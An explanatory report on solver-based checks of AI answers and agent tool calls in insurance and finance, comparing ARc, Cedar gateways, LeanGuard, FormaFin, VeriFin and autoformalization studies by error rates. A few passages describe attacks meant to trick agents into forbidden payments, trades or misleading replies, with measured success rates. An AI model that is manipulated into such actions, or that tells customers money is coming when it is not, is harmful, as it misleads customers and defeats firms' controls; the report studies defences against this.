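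The solver found the answer satisfiable because it treated the number of credits as an unstated fact, and the answer is true of a visitor who buys none. That verdict may seem too lenient for an answer that would turn away someone who can afford to enter. But the visitor wanted to know whether any number of credits would be enough, and the logic that ARc uses has no direct way to express that. A satisfiable verdict is still enough to block the answer.

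The models date from 2025, and a current one may well solve the puzzle. The researchers also chose the example to illustrate their system, so it doesn't show how often a solver outperforms an LLM judge. ARc's measured error rates are better evidence of that.

The result also depends on how one reads the price list. In ARc's rules, half of the "final admission" means half of $38.125, which includes the processing fee. If the limit were half of the discounted ticket alone, the visitor could use only 10 credits, the total would be $37.54, and the chatbot would have been right. The solver calculates exactly under either reading but can't determine which one the park intended.

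### From a verdict to a decision

AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that ARc only returns findings and does not block answers itself. The firm's own software has to act on those findings by holding the answer back, rewriting it or passing it to an employee.

When an answer contains several claims, the overall result is the worst of the individual verdicts. AWS recommends sending a Valid answer to the customer and recording the rules that support it, so the firm can show them to an auditor. It recommends rewriting or blocking an Invalid answer. If an answer is Satisfiable, the assistant can add the missing condition or ask the customer about it.

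Even a Valid answer can contain parts that ARc didn't test. In the hospital example, "You'll receive $800 by Friday" could be judged Valid based on the amount, even though ARc didn't check the date. ARc lists the text it couldn't translate, and AWS tells firms to treat this as a warning, which software will miss if it checks only for the word "Valid".

The check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. ARc can't begin checking until the answer is complete, so an assistant can't display its reply word by word the way most chatbots do. ARc supports only US English.

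Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Prove It, Part 2* that AWS would charge $13.60 a month to check 100,000 short answers against one rule set with ARc, whereas employees would cost $80,000 to review them all. AWS sells the software, and the comparison makes it look cheaper than it is by leaving out the cost of the experts who vet the rules and the employees who deal with the answers that ARc doesn't approve.

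### Checking what an agent does

A payment instruction has a fixed form, whereas customers and assistants can say the same thing in many ways. An agent acts by making a tool call, which sends another program the name of an operation and a value for each field. To settle the hospital claim, it might call `settle_claim` with a claim number, a bank account and an amount of 800. The checker can read the amount without a language model to interpret it.

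*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes this kind of check in AWS's service for running agents. A gateway intercepts each tool call and compares it with the firm's rules before the call reaches the tool. Firms write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language for permissions. A Cedar rule specifies who may perform which operation, on what, and under which conditions. The gateway blocks any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call always overrides one that permits it. For instance, an insurer could let an agent settle claims up to $1,000 but forbid all payments to a bank account the customer added that day.

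Because the gateway is separate from the agent, a customer can't bypass the rules by persuading the agent to ignore them. AWS also tests the rules before they take effect and warns the firm if a rule would allow everything, block everything or do nothing.

These tests can't show whether a rule matches what the firm wanted. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a tool for refunds of "$500 or less", but the Cedar rule below that description permits only amounts under 500. The rule is valid code, yet it would block a refund of exactly $500. The error matters little in a tutorial, but insurance policies contain many such limits, such as "from age 80" and "from day 31", and a similar error there would give every customer exactly at the limit the wrong result.

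LeanGuard, a research system, can also take account of what happened earlier. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote the system's rules in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. LeanGuard allows a call only if at least one rule permits it, no rule forbids it, and it meets every applicable requirement. If a fact the rules need is missing or malformed, LeanGuard blocks the call.

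The requirements can refer to earlier events. An insurer could require the agent to read the claim file before paying and to pay each claim only once. LeanGuard records a payment before sending it, so an agent that receives no confirmation can't try again and pay twice. A customer's approval applies to one exact action. If she approves $800 to one account, the agent can't use that approval to send $900 or to pay a different account.

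The researchers proved that whenever LeanGuard allows a call, the call satisfies the rules as written. They then tested it on 278 simulated customer service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms, using five language models of different sizes. The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls without LeanGuard and none with it, as the proof guarantees. Blocking calls can also prevent an agent from finishing its work, though this effect was less certain. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without LeanGuard, 70.9% when it explained each refusal, and 68.9% when it refused without an explanation. The difference between the first two figures could be due to chance.

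A second experiment tested attempts to trick an agent into doing harm. Direct attacks succeeded 57.9% of the time without LeanGuard and 5.9% with it. But the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the researchers had given them permission to read data but not to change it. In finance, the success rates for attacks and legitimate tasks both fell to zero. A checker that blocks every transaction also blocks the fraudulent ones, so this result is little evidence of how LeanGuard would perform in a working bank.

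A check on an agent's actions also does not cover what the agent tells people. In customer service and travel, attacks that caused harm through the wording of a reply still succeeded 30.2% of the time. An agent could refuse to pay an invalid claim but still tell the customer that the money was on its way. A firm whose agents both talk to people and take actions needs to check their replies as well as their tool calls.

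The Lean-Agent Protocol applies the same approach to finance. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes using a language model to translate a firm's limits into Lean, for example a ban on trades above 10% of the capital available that day. When an agent proposes a trade, software combines the trade's details with current data, and Lean tries to prove that the trade stays within the limits. The trade goes ahead only if the proof succeeds.

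This is a design with no measured results. Rashie expects a check to take about five millionths of a second, but that figure comes from AWS's tests of Cedar, not from tests of the protocol. The paper's sample trade is an order for 50,000 Apple shares at the market price, so it doesn't include the price needed to compare the order with 10% of capital. The software would have to get a price from somewhere else, and the price could change before the trade went through. LeanGuard blocks market orders that come without a price.

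The newest system, AWS's Greenlight, checks whole sequences of actions. AWS released a preview on 1 December 2026, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*. Firms describe their rules in plain language, and the software converts them into logic. It also looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together, according to Millward (2026) in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*. For example, an insurer's agent that can both update customers' bank details and pay claims could send a customer's payout to a thief.

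### What the guarantee depends on

These checks offer a mathematical guarantee only if the rule set and the translation are correct and the facts are true. The systems differ in how much they rely on each condition. The conditions apply both to AWS's description of its checks as mathematically sound and to Rashie's promise that firms will be "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations".

| System | What it checks | Does a language model translate the output? | Where the facts come from | Status |
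|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc | Written answers | Yes | The conversation | Commercial service |
| Cedar rules in AgentCore | Tool calls | No | The call and the user's identity | Commercial service |
| LeanGuard | Tool calls | No | The firm's records and a log of earlier events | Research system |
| Lean-Agent Protocol | Trades and other tool calls | No | The call and current data, such as available capital | Proposed design |

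Every system in the table needs correct rules, but a correct verdict doesn't show that the rules are correct. AWS's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with Automated Reasoning checks* demonstrates ARc on the manual of a car insurer that rejects new customers with three or more accidents. ARc correctly returned Invalid when a model called a driver with four accidents and three drink-driving offences an acceptable risk. But the rule behind that verdict was that a driver is acceptable "if and only if" they have no more than two violations. Taken literally, it would also allow a new customer with four accidents and no violations, whom the insurer would reject. AWS recommends that users edit the rules ARc generates.

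Translating the output is mainly a problem for ARc. If all three models recorded the pneumonia as an accident outside professional sport, the solver would approve the $800. Checks on tool calls largely avoid this risk, although firms may still use a language model to draft the rules. Rashie acknowledges that an attacker who manipulated the model at that stage could get a forbidden trade approved. The paper proposes running the software in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. But a sandbox can't stop a trade that the checker has authorised, because the software is supposed to make authorised trades.

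Ensuring that the facts are correct is harder, because logic can't supply them. If the customer in the hospital example is 81 but gives her age as 78, ARc will approve a payment that the policy excludes. An insurer could reduce this risk by adding the date of birth from its own records to the text that ARc checks. LeanGuard takes its facts from the firm's systems instead of from the agent, but those systems can also be wrong. Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), points out that Greenlight's proofs depend on each tool accurately reporting what it did. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the proof can't detect the mistake.

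For agents, the firm also has to route every action through the checker. LeanGuard's guarantee applies only if every call with real consequences passes through it. Dickson notes a similar limit in Greenlight, which analyzes the gateway the firm specifies but doesn't establish that the agent has no access to another. An insurer could prove that its claims gateway never pays more than $200 a night and still lose money if the agent can use an old payments system that was never disconnected.

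## How many wrong answers do the checks catch, and how many right ones do they block?

A check can fail because of errors in its rules, translations or facts, and only testing can show how often it does. In tests so far, solver-based checkers have let few wrong answers through, but they have also blocked right ones. ARc blocked most of the right answers that were written in ordinary prose.

### ARc's results

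An and colleagues tested ARc on ConditionalQA-logic, a set of 563 questions and answers about 59 documents. They took 377 right answers from an existing dataset in which many answers hold only under certain conditions. They made most of the wrong answers by deleting a necessary condition from a right one (56 answers), changing a right one so that it contradicted the document (112), or merging contradictory answers (4). The other 14 questions have no answer in the documents.

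ARc judged each answer three times, because language models don't always translate the same text in the same way. That makes 1,689 decisions. These are the results at the strictest setting, which requires three translations to agree:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 169 | 10 | 179 |
| Not approved | 962 | 548 | 1,510 |
| Total | 1,131 | 558 | 1,689 |

"Not approved" includes every verdict except Valid, even those where the solver never tested the answer because the translations disagreed.

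The same four numbers look excellent or poor depending on how one divides them:

| Measure | What it means | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Share of all decisions that are not false approvals | 1 − 10/1,689 | 99.4% |
| False-positive rate | Share of wrong answers that ARc approved | 10/558 | 1.8% |
| Precision | Share of approved answers that were right | 169/179 | 94.4% |
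| Recall | Share of right answers that ARc approved | 169/1,131 | 14.9% |

So ARc approved only 10 wrong answers, but it held back 962 right ones, and about one approval in 18 was a mistake.

Of the four measures, soundness makes a checker look best. A checker that approved nothing would score 100% because it would make no false approvals, even though no customer would get an answer. One that approved everything would score 67.0% on this test, which is the share of answers that are right. The score also depends on the assistant's accuracy. If an assistant is wrong once in 100 answers, a checker that approves everything scores 99%.

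An and colleagues acknowledge that a checker can raise its soundness by abstaining, and they also report recall. They chose soundness because their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any one conversation is to end in a false approval. That is reasonable, but soundness measures the assistant and the checker together.

On soundness alone, an older research system called LINC did better than ARc, scoring 99.9% with a single false approval. But it approved only 75 right answers, and in 696 of the 1,689 cases it failed to produce usable logic.

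### How LLM judges did on the same answers

The researchers gave the same answers to LLM judges, mainly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One version used extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it replies. They also tested SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether an answer is consistent with other answers that a model generates.

| Method | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Soundness | Recall |
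|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 14.9% |
| ARc, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 16.9% |
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 28.0% |
| Three LLM judgements, unanimous | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 32.4% |
| One LLM judge | 400 | 35 | 97.9% | 35.4% |
| One LLM judge, extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 55.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 93.0% | 86.3% |

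With a single translation, ARc performed much like three judgements that had to be unanimous, with slightly fewer false approvals and slightly more false blocks. The solver itself therefore seems to have added little on this test. Most of ARc's advantage came from requiring three translations to agree, which removed 17 false approvals but also 148 correct ones. Requiring unanimity from the judges cut their false approvals only from 35 to 30.

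A third of the answers in this test are wrong, and a bank would hardly release an assistant that bad. Suppose instead that an assistant gets 5% of its answers wrong, and that the error rates in the table still apply. For every 1,000 answers:

| | ARc, three translations agree | LLM judge, extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers approved (of 50) | 0.9 | 4.4 |
| Right answers approved (of 950) | 142 | 522 |
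| Right answers held back | 808 | 428 |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Answers approved by either method are about equally likely to be right. ARc approves fewer wrong answers in total, mostly because it approves fewer answers.

ARc prevents 3.5 more false approvals than the judge but causes about 380 more false blocks, or roughly 109 for each extra false approval it prevents. If every blocked answer goes to an employee who gets it right, and each review costs the 80 cents implied by AWS's comparison with human reviewers, ARc is cheaper than the judge when a wrong answer costs the firm more than about $87 on average. Air Canada's wrong answer cost several times that, but one about where to find a tab in an online account usually costs much less.

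Both methods would probably do better with current models, since ARc also relies on language models for its translations, but it isn't clear which would improve more. ARc was at a disadvantage in the test because nobody had vetted the rule sets. An and colleagues also warn that their mechanical alterations may not resemble the mistakes language models make.

ARc's rules can also help a judge reject wrong answers. In a slightly smaller test, three judges given the encoded rules in place of the document approved 18 wrong answers instead of 26, but they also approved fewer right answers, 259 instead of 304.

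### What "up to 99% accuracy" measures

Amazon instead advertises ARc's accuracy. When the service became generally available in August 2025, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The accompanying blog post was titled *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeated the claim in June 2026. None of the three announcements defines accuracy.

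ARc recognised 14.9% of the correct answers on ConditionalQA-logic, a measure called recall, but a reader could easily take the phrase to mean that it recognises 99 of every 100. In statistics, accuracy usually means the share of all decisions that are right. For ARc's strictest setting, that is (169 + 548)/1,689, or 42.4%, below the 67.0% a checker would get by approving everything.

Soundness is the measure that does reach 99%, and Bayless and colleagues already used that word in the first version of the ARc paper, three months after the launch. AWS may have had a different test in mind, and "up to" could describe a best case. But a bank that plans its staffing around 99% accuracy could find most of its assistant's correct answers waiting in a queue.

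### Vetting the rules and rewriting the answers

One way firms can reduce false blocks is to have experts correct the rules, as An and colleagues did with Ryanair's refund terms. They tested 62 statements and answers against the rules before and after the corrections. Beforehand, ARc approved 11 of the 44 right ones and 2 of the 18 wrong ones. Afterwards, it approved 20 of the right ones and none of the wrong ones, which raised soundness to 100% and recall to 45.5%.

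This result is encouraging, but 18 wrong answers is a small sample. A checker that approved one wrong answer in ten would still catch all 18 about 15% of the time. Only about a third of the tests were new to the people who revised the rules. Even the vetted rules also blocked more than half of the right answers.

The other way is to let the assistant rewrite an answer using ARc's feedback. In a test with vetted rules from six businesses' customer documents, ARc rated 9% of the answers Valid at first and 46% after three rounds of rewriting. Within five rounds, rewriting turned 69% of the Satisfiable answers into Valid ones, usually by adding a missing condition. It never made an Impossible answer Valid, which makes sense if the rules contradict each other, because changing the answer can't fix that.

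ARc graded these rewritten answers itself, so the 46% measures how many it approved, not how many were right. The 14 questions that the ConditionalQA-logic documents don't answer provide a small independent test, because any approved answer to one of them is presumably a mistake. After up to ten rounds of rewriting, ARc had approved an answer to 1 of the 14, the three LLM judges to 9, and a single judge using the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 to all 14.

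Each rewrite is another chance for a wrong answer to pass the check. The 1.8% false-positive rate applies to a single attempt, so a firm that lets its assistant try again should measure errors after the last attempt.

### Loan covenants as formulas

Checkers have done much better on numbers. The covenant study by Hall and Eiers includes CovenantBench, a benchmark of 143 covenants from loan agreements filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. For each covenant, the researchers made up certificates in which a borrower reports its figures. Some borrowers are 1% or 5% past a limit, others are 1%, 5% or 20% inside it, and some certificates have figures missing. The 1,064 certificates give 2,527 questions of three kinds.

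Take a covenant that limits debt to three times yearly earnings, and a borrower with $270 million of debt and $100 million of earnings:

- The borrower complies, because its debt is 2.7 times earnings.
- Its earnings cushion is 10%, because earnings could fall to $90 million before it broke the limit.
- Its debt capacity is $30 million, because it could borrow that much more.

FormaFin, the method in the study, trains a small language model to write each covenant as a formula, which a solver can then use to answer all three questions for any certificate. The main version has about seven billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), small enough for a lender to run on its own computers without sending confidential agreements elsewhere.

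Covenants don't come with correct formulas for a model to learn from, so Hall and Eiers first had a larger model write formulas for 1,000 covenants. They discarded the formulas that failed automatic checks and trained the small model to imitate the remaining 789. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the small model makes several attempts at each covenant and learns from their scores.

Each formula's score depends on tests at and around the covenant's limit. If debt may be "not more than 3.0" times earnings, the solver tests the formula at 2.94, 3.00 and 3.06. A correct formula allows the first two and rejects the third. An unusable formula scores 0, and any other scores 0.3 plus 0.7 times the share of tests it passes. If the model writes "less than 3", the formula fails the test at 3.00 and scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 2/3, or about 0.77. The lower score discourages this mistake, which is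 the same one as in AWS's rule for refunds of "$500 or less".

Before training, the small model's formulas gave the right answer 53.2% of the time. Imitation training raised this to 85.8%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 94.8%. When the untrained model answered directly from the covenant, it scored 64.8%, and the best of three larger open models scored 88.8%. Versions of FormaFin built on two other small models reached 92.6% and 96.8%.

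FormaFin scored 88.8% on the 27 covenants with changing dates or special conditions and 96.3% on the others. The lower figure is probably the better guide for insurance, where conditions are very common.

### Checking a model that is usually right

Hall and Eiers then used the formulas to check other models' answers, flagging every answer that differed from the one computed from the formulas. This check caught 95.6% to 99.7% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, and flagged 4.3% to 5.7% of the right ones.

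The strongest model they checked was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which answered 97.0% of the questions correctly. Three per cent of 2,527 is about 76 wrong answers. The formulas caught 95.6% of them, so about 3 slipped through. But they also flagged 5.7% of the 2,451 right answers, which is about 140. The table repeats the calculation for two weaker models:

| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.3-70B | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
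|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.1% | 78.0% | 97.0% |
| Wrong answers | 1,918 | 556 | 76 |
| Wrong answers that slip through | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Right answers | 609 | 1,971 | 2,451 |
| Right answers flagged | 32 | 108 | 140 |
| Share of flags that are false | 2% | 16% | 66% |

The checker is about equally good in all three columns, but the number of mistakes to find differs. A flagged answer from Mistral-7B is almost certainly wrong, but two out of three flags on Claude's answers are false alarms. An employee who keeps finding that the AI was right may start approving flagged answers without checking them, including the 72 or so that are actually wrong.

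The formulas are less accurate than Claude, but they are a useful check on it because the two seldom make the same mistake. The error rate was 3.0% across all of Claude's answers and about 0.1% among those that passed the check. The catch rate is uncertain because it is based on so few mistakes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 87.5% to 100%, so between zero and nine wrong answers might get through.

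Comparing two formulas for each covenant can remove most of the false alarms. Hall and Eiers trained the small model twice, from different random starting points in the second stage, and used the solver to compare the resulting formulas. The two formulas were equivalent for 132 of the 143 covenants. On those 132, the checker flagged at most 0.8% of right answers and still caught at least 94.4% of wrong ones. The other 11 covenants go to an analyst, which is manageable because the analyst has to settle each formula only once and the lender can then reuse it every quarter.

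### Why a proof finds mistakes that tests miss

Hall and Eiers could also use the solver to check whether a formula matched the benchmark's reference formula for every possible certificate, not only the ones they had made up. Over three training runs, 397 formulas gave the correct answer for every certificate in the benchmark. The solver showed that 50 of them, or about one in eight, still differed from the reference.

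In 47 of the 50, the formula applied a covenant before it took effect. For example, if a limit of three times earnings starts on 31 March 2027 and the model leaves out the date, the formula gives the right answer on every later day. But on 31 December 2026, it would report a borrower at 3.5 times earnings as breaching a limit that didn't yet apply. The benchmark couldn't reveal this mistake because it had no certificates from before a covenant's start date.

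The solver searches for any set of figures, dates and conditions on which two formulas disagree, and either finds one or proves that none exists. Nobody has to think of the right test in advance. The solver also returns any case it finds, which shows an analyst where to look.

Better tests would have narrowed the gap considerably. Hall and Eiers took 71 formulas that the solver had shown to differ from the reference and ran each on 1,000 random certificates with dates from 1990 to 2030. These tests revealed the difference in all but two of the formulas. A firm without a solver could find most such errors by random testing, as long as it varies the dates as well as the amounts.

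A proof also needs a reference formula, which a lender with a new covenant doesn't have. The lender can compare two models' formulas, but both may contain the same error. Of the 132 covenants on which the two trained versions agreed, 19 had formulas that differed from the reference, again mostly around start dates. Formulas from different model families agreed less often, on 78% to 79% of covenants, but when they agreed, 99.9% to 100% of the resulting answers were right.

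Hall and Eiers used two models, rather than lawyers or lenders, to write the references. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and another model read each covenant separately, and Hall and Eiers kept only the covenants on which the two agreed exactly. This favours simple covenants, and an error that both models made would count as the right answer. Claude's score of 97.0% may also be too high, because Claude helped write the references.

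The certificates are simpler than real ones. They give "earnings" as a single amount, so the test doesn't involve deciding what counts as earnings under a particular agreement. The agreements date from 1993 to 2015, mostly before 2009, and cover only US public companies. The study is good evidence that formulas can catch errors in applying a clear numerical limit, but it doesn't show how many errors a lender would catch across a whole loan agreement.

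### Figures from company accounts

VeriFin (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) checks figures that a language model has taken from company accounts, such as Apple's total operating expenses for 2025. US companies file their accounts in XBRL, a format that labels each number with its meaning, period and unit. A language model interprets the question, and software fetches the labelled numbers. The formula comes from the question, the filing or a list of standard definitions, but never from the answer being checked. For Apple, VeriFin adds $34,550 million for research and development to $27,601 million for selling and administration. A solver then compares the total with the model's answer. If VeriFin can't find the numbers or the formula, it abstains.

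VeriFin approved no wrong answers in any of 18 tests, which combined six models with three sets of questions. Some tests were much more demanding than others because they had more wrong answers to catch. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got only 3 of 600 questions wrong on XBRLFiling, the researchers' own benchmark. VeriFin rejected all 3, and an LLM judge mistakenly approved only one. The weaker Llama-3.1-8B produced 460 wrong answers, and VeriFin rejected them all.

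A better checker can let through more right answers while stopping more wrong ones. In one test, on XBRLFiling answers from the model Qwen3-30B, VeriFin approved 304 right answers and no wrong ones, while the judge approved 166 right and 87 wrong.

With a stronger model and a different benchmark, catching more wrong answers again meant blocking more right ones. On 403 questions about financial reports from the existing TAT-DQA dataset, the judge approved nearly everything GPT-5.5 wrote, including 31 wrong answers. VeriFin approved none of those 31, but it passed only 282 right answers, compared with about 370 for the judge. It blocked roughly three right answers for every wrong one it blocked.

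VeriFin also raised false alarms on GPT-5.5's XBRLFiling answers, where 37 of the 40 answers it rejected were right. This happened even though XBRLFiling suits VeriFin. The questions come from sums that companies declare in their filings, and VeriFin can use those same sums to check the answers.

Hall and colleagues traced some of the false blocks to misreadings before the solver started. In one case, VeriFin compared a correct figure for 2025 with data for 2026. A mistake like this usually blocks a right answer and seldom approves a wrong one, because a wrong answer passes only if it happens to contain the same wrong number as the check. The risk of a false approval is much higher with yes-or-no answers, because a faulty check and a faulty answer can easily both come out as "yes". This is probably one reason why VeriFin made no false approvals and ARc made some.

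AuditFlow looks for errors in the filings themselves. *AUDITFLOW* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,000 figures that broke known accounting rules. For each one, it had to give both the reported number and the number the rules implied. Fixed software checks got both right in 86.7% of cases without any language model. The score was 87.7% when agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 decided what to investigate and could overrule a check that found nothing. Three of the six models tested did worse than the software alone.

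Every figure in that test was wrong, so the test doesn't penalize a system that would also flag correct figures. Wang and colleagues also compared a narrow and a wide version of one rule, which says that certain figures can't be negative. When the agents had to follow the checks, the wide version raised accuracy with Claude from 69.7% to 86.7%. But it also covers some figures that can legitimately be negative, such as a company's accumulated losses, so it might cause false alarms that the test can't count.

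*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) counted both caught errors and false alarms, using accounts from 43 large US companies and altered copies with one wrong number each. A program with 15 fixed rules flagged none of the original accounts but found only 52.8% of the errors. With 30 rules, it found every error but also flagged every original account. Some of the added rules assumed the data were complete. One compared a company's spending on equipment with its total cash flow from investments, but that total also includes items such as acquisitions, so the two numbers rarely match even when both are right.

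Language models made a similar mistake when given instructions that listed simplified sums to check. In nine of 14 test runs, they flagged at least 95% of the correct accounts. One run found every error and flagged none of the correct accounts, but stray decimals had given some of the errors away. When Panda rounded the altered numbers, as real accounts do, the same model found only 79% of the errors.

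## Can language models translate rules and insurance contracts into correct code?

The false alarms in FinVerBench came from rules that left out special cases. Similar omissions can occur when someone translates a contract or regulation into code. Researchers call this step formalization, or autoformalization when a language model does it.

Since early 2025, language models have become much better at translating rules and insurance contracts into code, and the strongest now translate precise instructions almost without error. The remaining errors are hard to find because the code usually runs and gives the right answer in ordinary cases.

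### Nine hospital claims

*Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (Kant, Nabi and colleagues, 2025) reports an early test on a simplified hospital policy from the insurer Chubb. The policy pays for hospital stays caused by sickness or accidental injury. It excludes injuries from skydiving or from military, police or fire service, and it doesn't cover anyone aged 80 or over. The customer must have a medical check-up within six months of the start date and send proof within seven.

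The researchers asked seven models nine questions about claims. Five of the models answered the same seven questions correctly (78%) in all ten trials and always missed the other two. In one of those two, the customer had punched himself in the face to show off to friends, so his injury was not an accident. In the other, the customer was a police officer whose son had bitten him on the ankle. The policy pays for his hospital stay because the bite had nothing to do with his police service.

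The models then had to translate the policy and the questions into Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules. Four models later attempted the task with guidance from an expert, and three of these were among the original seven or similar to them.

| Model | Answering directly | Prolog without guidance | Prolog with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 (a preview version in the first two tests) | 88% | 89% | 100% |
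| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 73% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81% | 63% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78% | 56% | Not tested |
| Mistral Large | 78% | 50% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78% | 41% | Not tested |
| OpenAI o3-mini | Not tested | Not tested | 100% |

Without guidance, six of the seven models did worse when they wrote Prolog code than when they answered directly. Much of the code was too ambiguous to run, so the researchers worked out by hand what it implied. The quality also varied between trials. GPT-4o got one question right in one trial and eight in another.

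DeepSeek-R1 sometimes joined the exclusions with "and" instead of "or". The policy rules out payment if the claimant was doing an excluded activity or is 80 or older, but that code required both. The insurer would pay a 30-year-old skydiver and an 85-year-old with pneumonia, and refuse only an 85-year-old skydiver. The policy's wording may have contributed to the mistake, because it lists the age limit among activities that can cause an injury.

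The guidance listed the facts that every claim would contain, such as the reason for the hospital stay, so that the rules and the claims used the same vocabulary. With this guidance, three of the four models each wrote five perfect encodings. DeepSeek-R1 lost marks partly because it left out a bracket.

But the guidance also made the task easier because the test claims were now written in Prolog, so the models no longer had to work out how to record a bite or a punch. A checker in daily use still has to do that for every new message.

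### A missing age test

Kant and colleagues also tested the models on two longer sections of a Stanford student health plan from the insurer Aetna, one on infertility and one on advanced reproductive technology. This time the guidance included helper rules (ready-made code for tasks such as finding a patient's latest test result) from CodeX's Insurance Analyst. OpenAI's o1 scored 95% on reproductive technology and 87% on infertility. The other three models scored between 37% and 72%.

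One passage deals with a blood test for FSH, a hormone that doctors measure to assess fertility. A patient who wants to use her own eggs has to meet these conditions:

- if she is 39 or older, she must have had the test within the last six months;
- if she is under 40, her latest result must be below 19;
- if she is 40 or older, all her results must be below 19.

GPT-4o encoded the split at age 40 but left out the requirement that patients aged 39 or over have been tested in the last six months. Its code would accept a 45-year-old with good results whose last test was two years ago. Checking the code with sample claims from patients under 39, or from patients with recent tests, would not reveal the omission. o3-mini applied an exception for women with premature ovarian failure to every woman aged 40 or over. Both mistakes would lead the insurer to approve treatment that the plan excludes.

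These scores are weak evidence of how current models perform, and the nine questions are too few to separate good encodings from nearly good ones. The benefit of a fixed vocabulary is more likely to last, since even a better model can't match the names used in the rest of a firm's software without being given them.

### Taiwanese penalties as code

In *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance*, Hsia, Yu and Jiang (2026) collected 87 cases in which Taiwan's Financial Supervisory Commission had penalised a firm. For each case, software found the articles the regulator cited and looked up related provisions. A language model then wrote the law and the facts as code for a solver. On average, each encoding had 13 variables and 31 logical statements.

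The researchers reviewed the code by hand and judged 75 of the 87 encodings (86.2%) correct on the first attempt. Typical mistakes were leaving out affected clients, keeping a fine where none applied, and writing statements that contradicted each other.

That is a respectable score on real statutes, but each encoding had to fit only one case, and the model had access to that case's outcome. A bank's rule set has to give the right answer for future customers.

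One of the cases shows how the method works. A life insurer was short of capital, and Taiwanese law sorts insurers into four levels by the ratio of their own capital to the capital that their risks require. The encoding sets these conditions for avoiding a penalty:

| Level | Capital ratio | Conditions for avoiding a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200% or more | None |
| 2 | 150% to just under 200% | Submit an improvement plan and carry it out |
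| 3 | 50% to just under 150% | The same, and both `person_removed` and `asset_approved` must be true |
| 4 | Under 50%, or negative net worth | Separate measures for level 4 |

The two variables at level 3 appear to stand for removing the person responsible and getting approval for certain assets. The insurer's ratio was 111.09%, which put it at level 3. It had submitted a plan but not carried it out. The solver combined these facts with the law and the statement "there is no penalty", and found they could not all be true. The insurer had therefore broken the rules, as the regulator had decided.

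The software uses this result to test the encoding. If the solver finds that the firm could have avoided a penalty, the model revises the code until the solver's result matches the regulator's decision. This test catches rules that are too lenient but can easily miss ones that are too strict. Suppose the model had written 300% instead of 200% as the upper limit of level 2. This insurer would still be at level 3 and in breach, so the encoding would pass, even though it would also require an improvement plan from a healthy insurer with a ratio of 250%. All 87 firms had received penalties, so the test included no compliant firms that could have revealed the mistake.

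### A correction that leaves out two steps

The software then looks for the smallest change that would make the firm compliant. It keeps the law fixed and lets the solver change the facts, with a penalty of one point for each stated fact changed. For the life insurer, the solver's only change was to have the firm carry out the improvement plan.

This advice is incomplete because an insurer at level 3 must also meet two other conditions. The case description mentioned neither, so the encoding left them as free variables, which the solver can freely set to true or false. To remove the penalty, the solver must have set both to true. The proposed correction lists only changes to stated facts, so it omits these conditions. An insurer that made only the listed changes could therefore breach the same encoded rules that produced the advice.

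Raising the insurer's capital from 111.09 to 200 is an equally small change, since it also alters only one fact, and it moves the insurer to level 1. The solver counts changed facts unless someone gives them different weights, so by default it gives raising that much capital the same weight as carrying out a plan.

A better test, the one behind ARc's Valid verdict, would check whether the insurer complies whatever the unstated facts are. The solver would then return a counterexample, such as an insurer that has carried out its plan but kept the person responsible, and the software could add the missing step to its advice.

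Hsia and colleagues report that their system was right about restoring compliance in 100% of cases, compared with 33.3% for a language model alone. The test had 63 solvable cases and 24 that the researchers made impossible by adding contradictory conditions. They used the solver's own output as the correct answer, so the 100% score only compares the solver with itself. The language model's score is more informative, because the model wrongly declared 50 of the 63 solvable cases impossible. This suggests that a solver should do the search for a consistent set of facts. Neither score shows that a firm could follow the advice and satisfy the regulator.

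The speed comparison also leaves out the time spent writing code. The solver identified the violations in a case in 0.021 seconds on average, and the model took 7 seconds. Writing the code for the solver took 37 seconds. An insurer that reuses a rule thousands of times would soon recover that time, but each of these encodings described a single case.

### Newer models on tax forms

In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) ran a much harder test, with answers from outside the system. They had models translate 26 US tax forms and their instructions into code, with a separate function for each box that needs a calculation. The program had more than 10,000 lines. They ran it on tax returns that accountants had written and the models had not seen. A return counted as correct only if every box was right.

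In the table, "after repair" means the model could first run its code on a separate set of practice returns and fix what went wrong. The researchers tried two ways of doing this, and the table gives the better result for each model.

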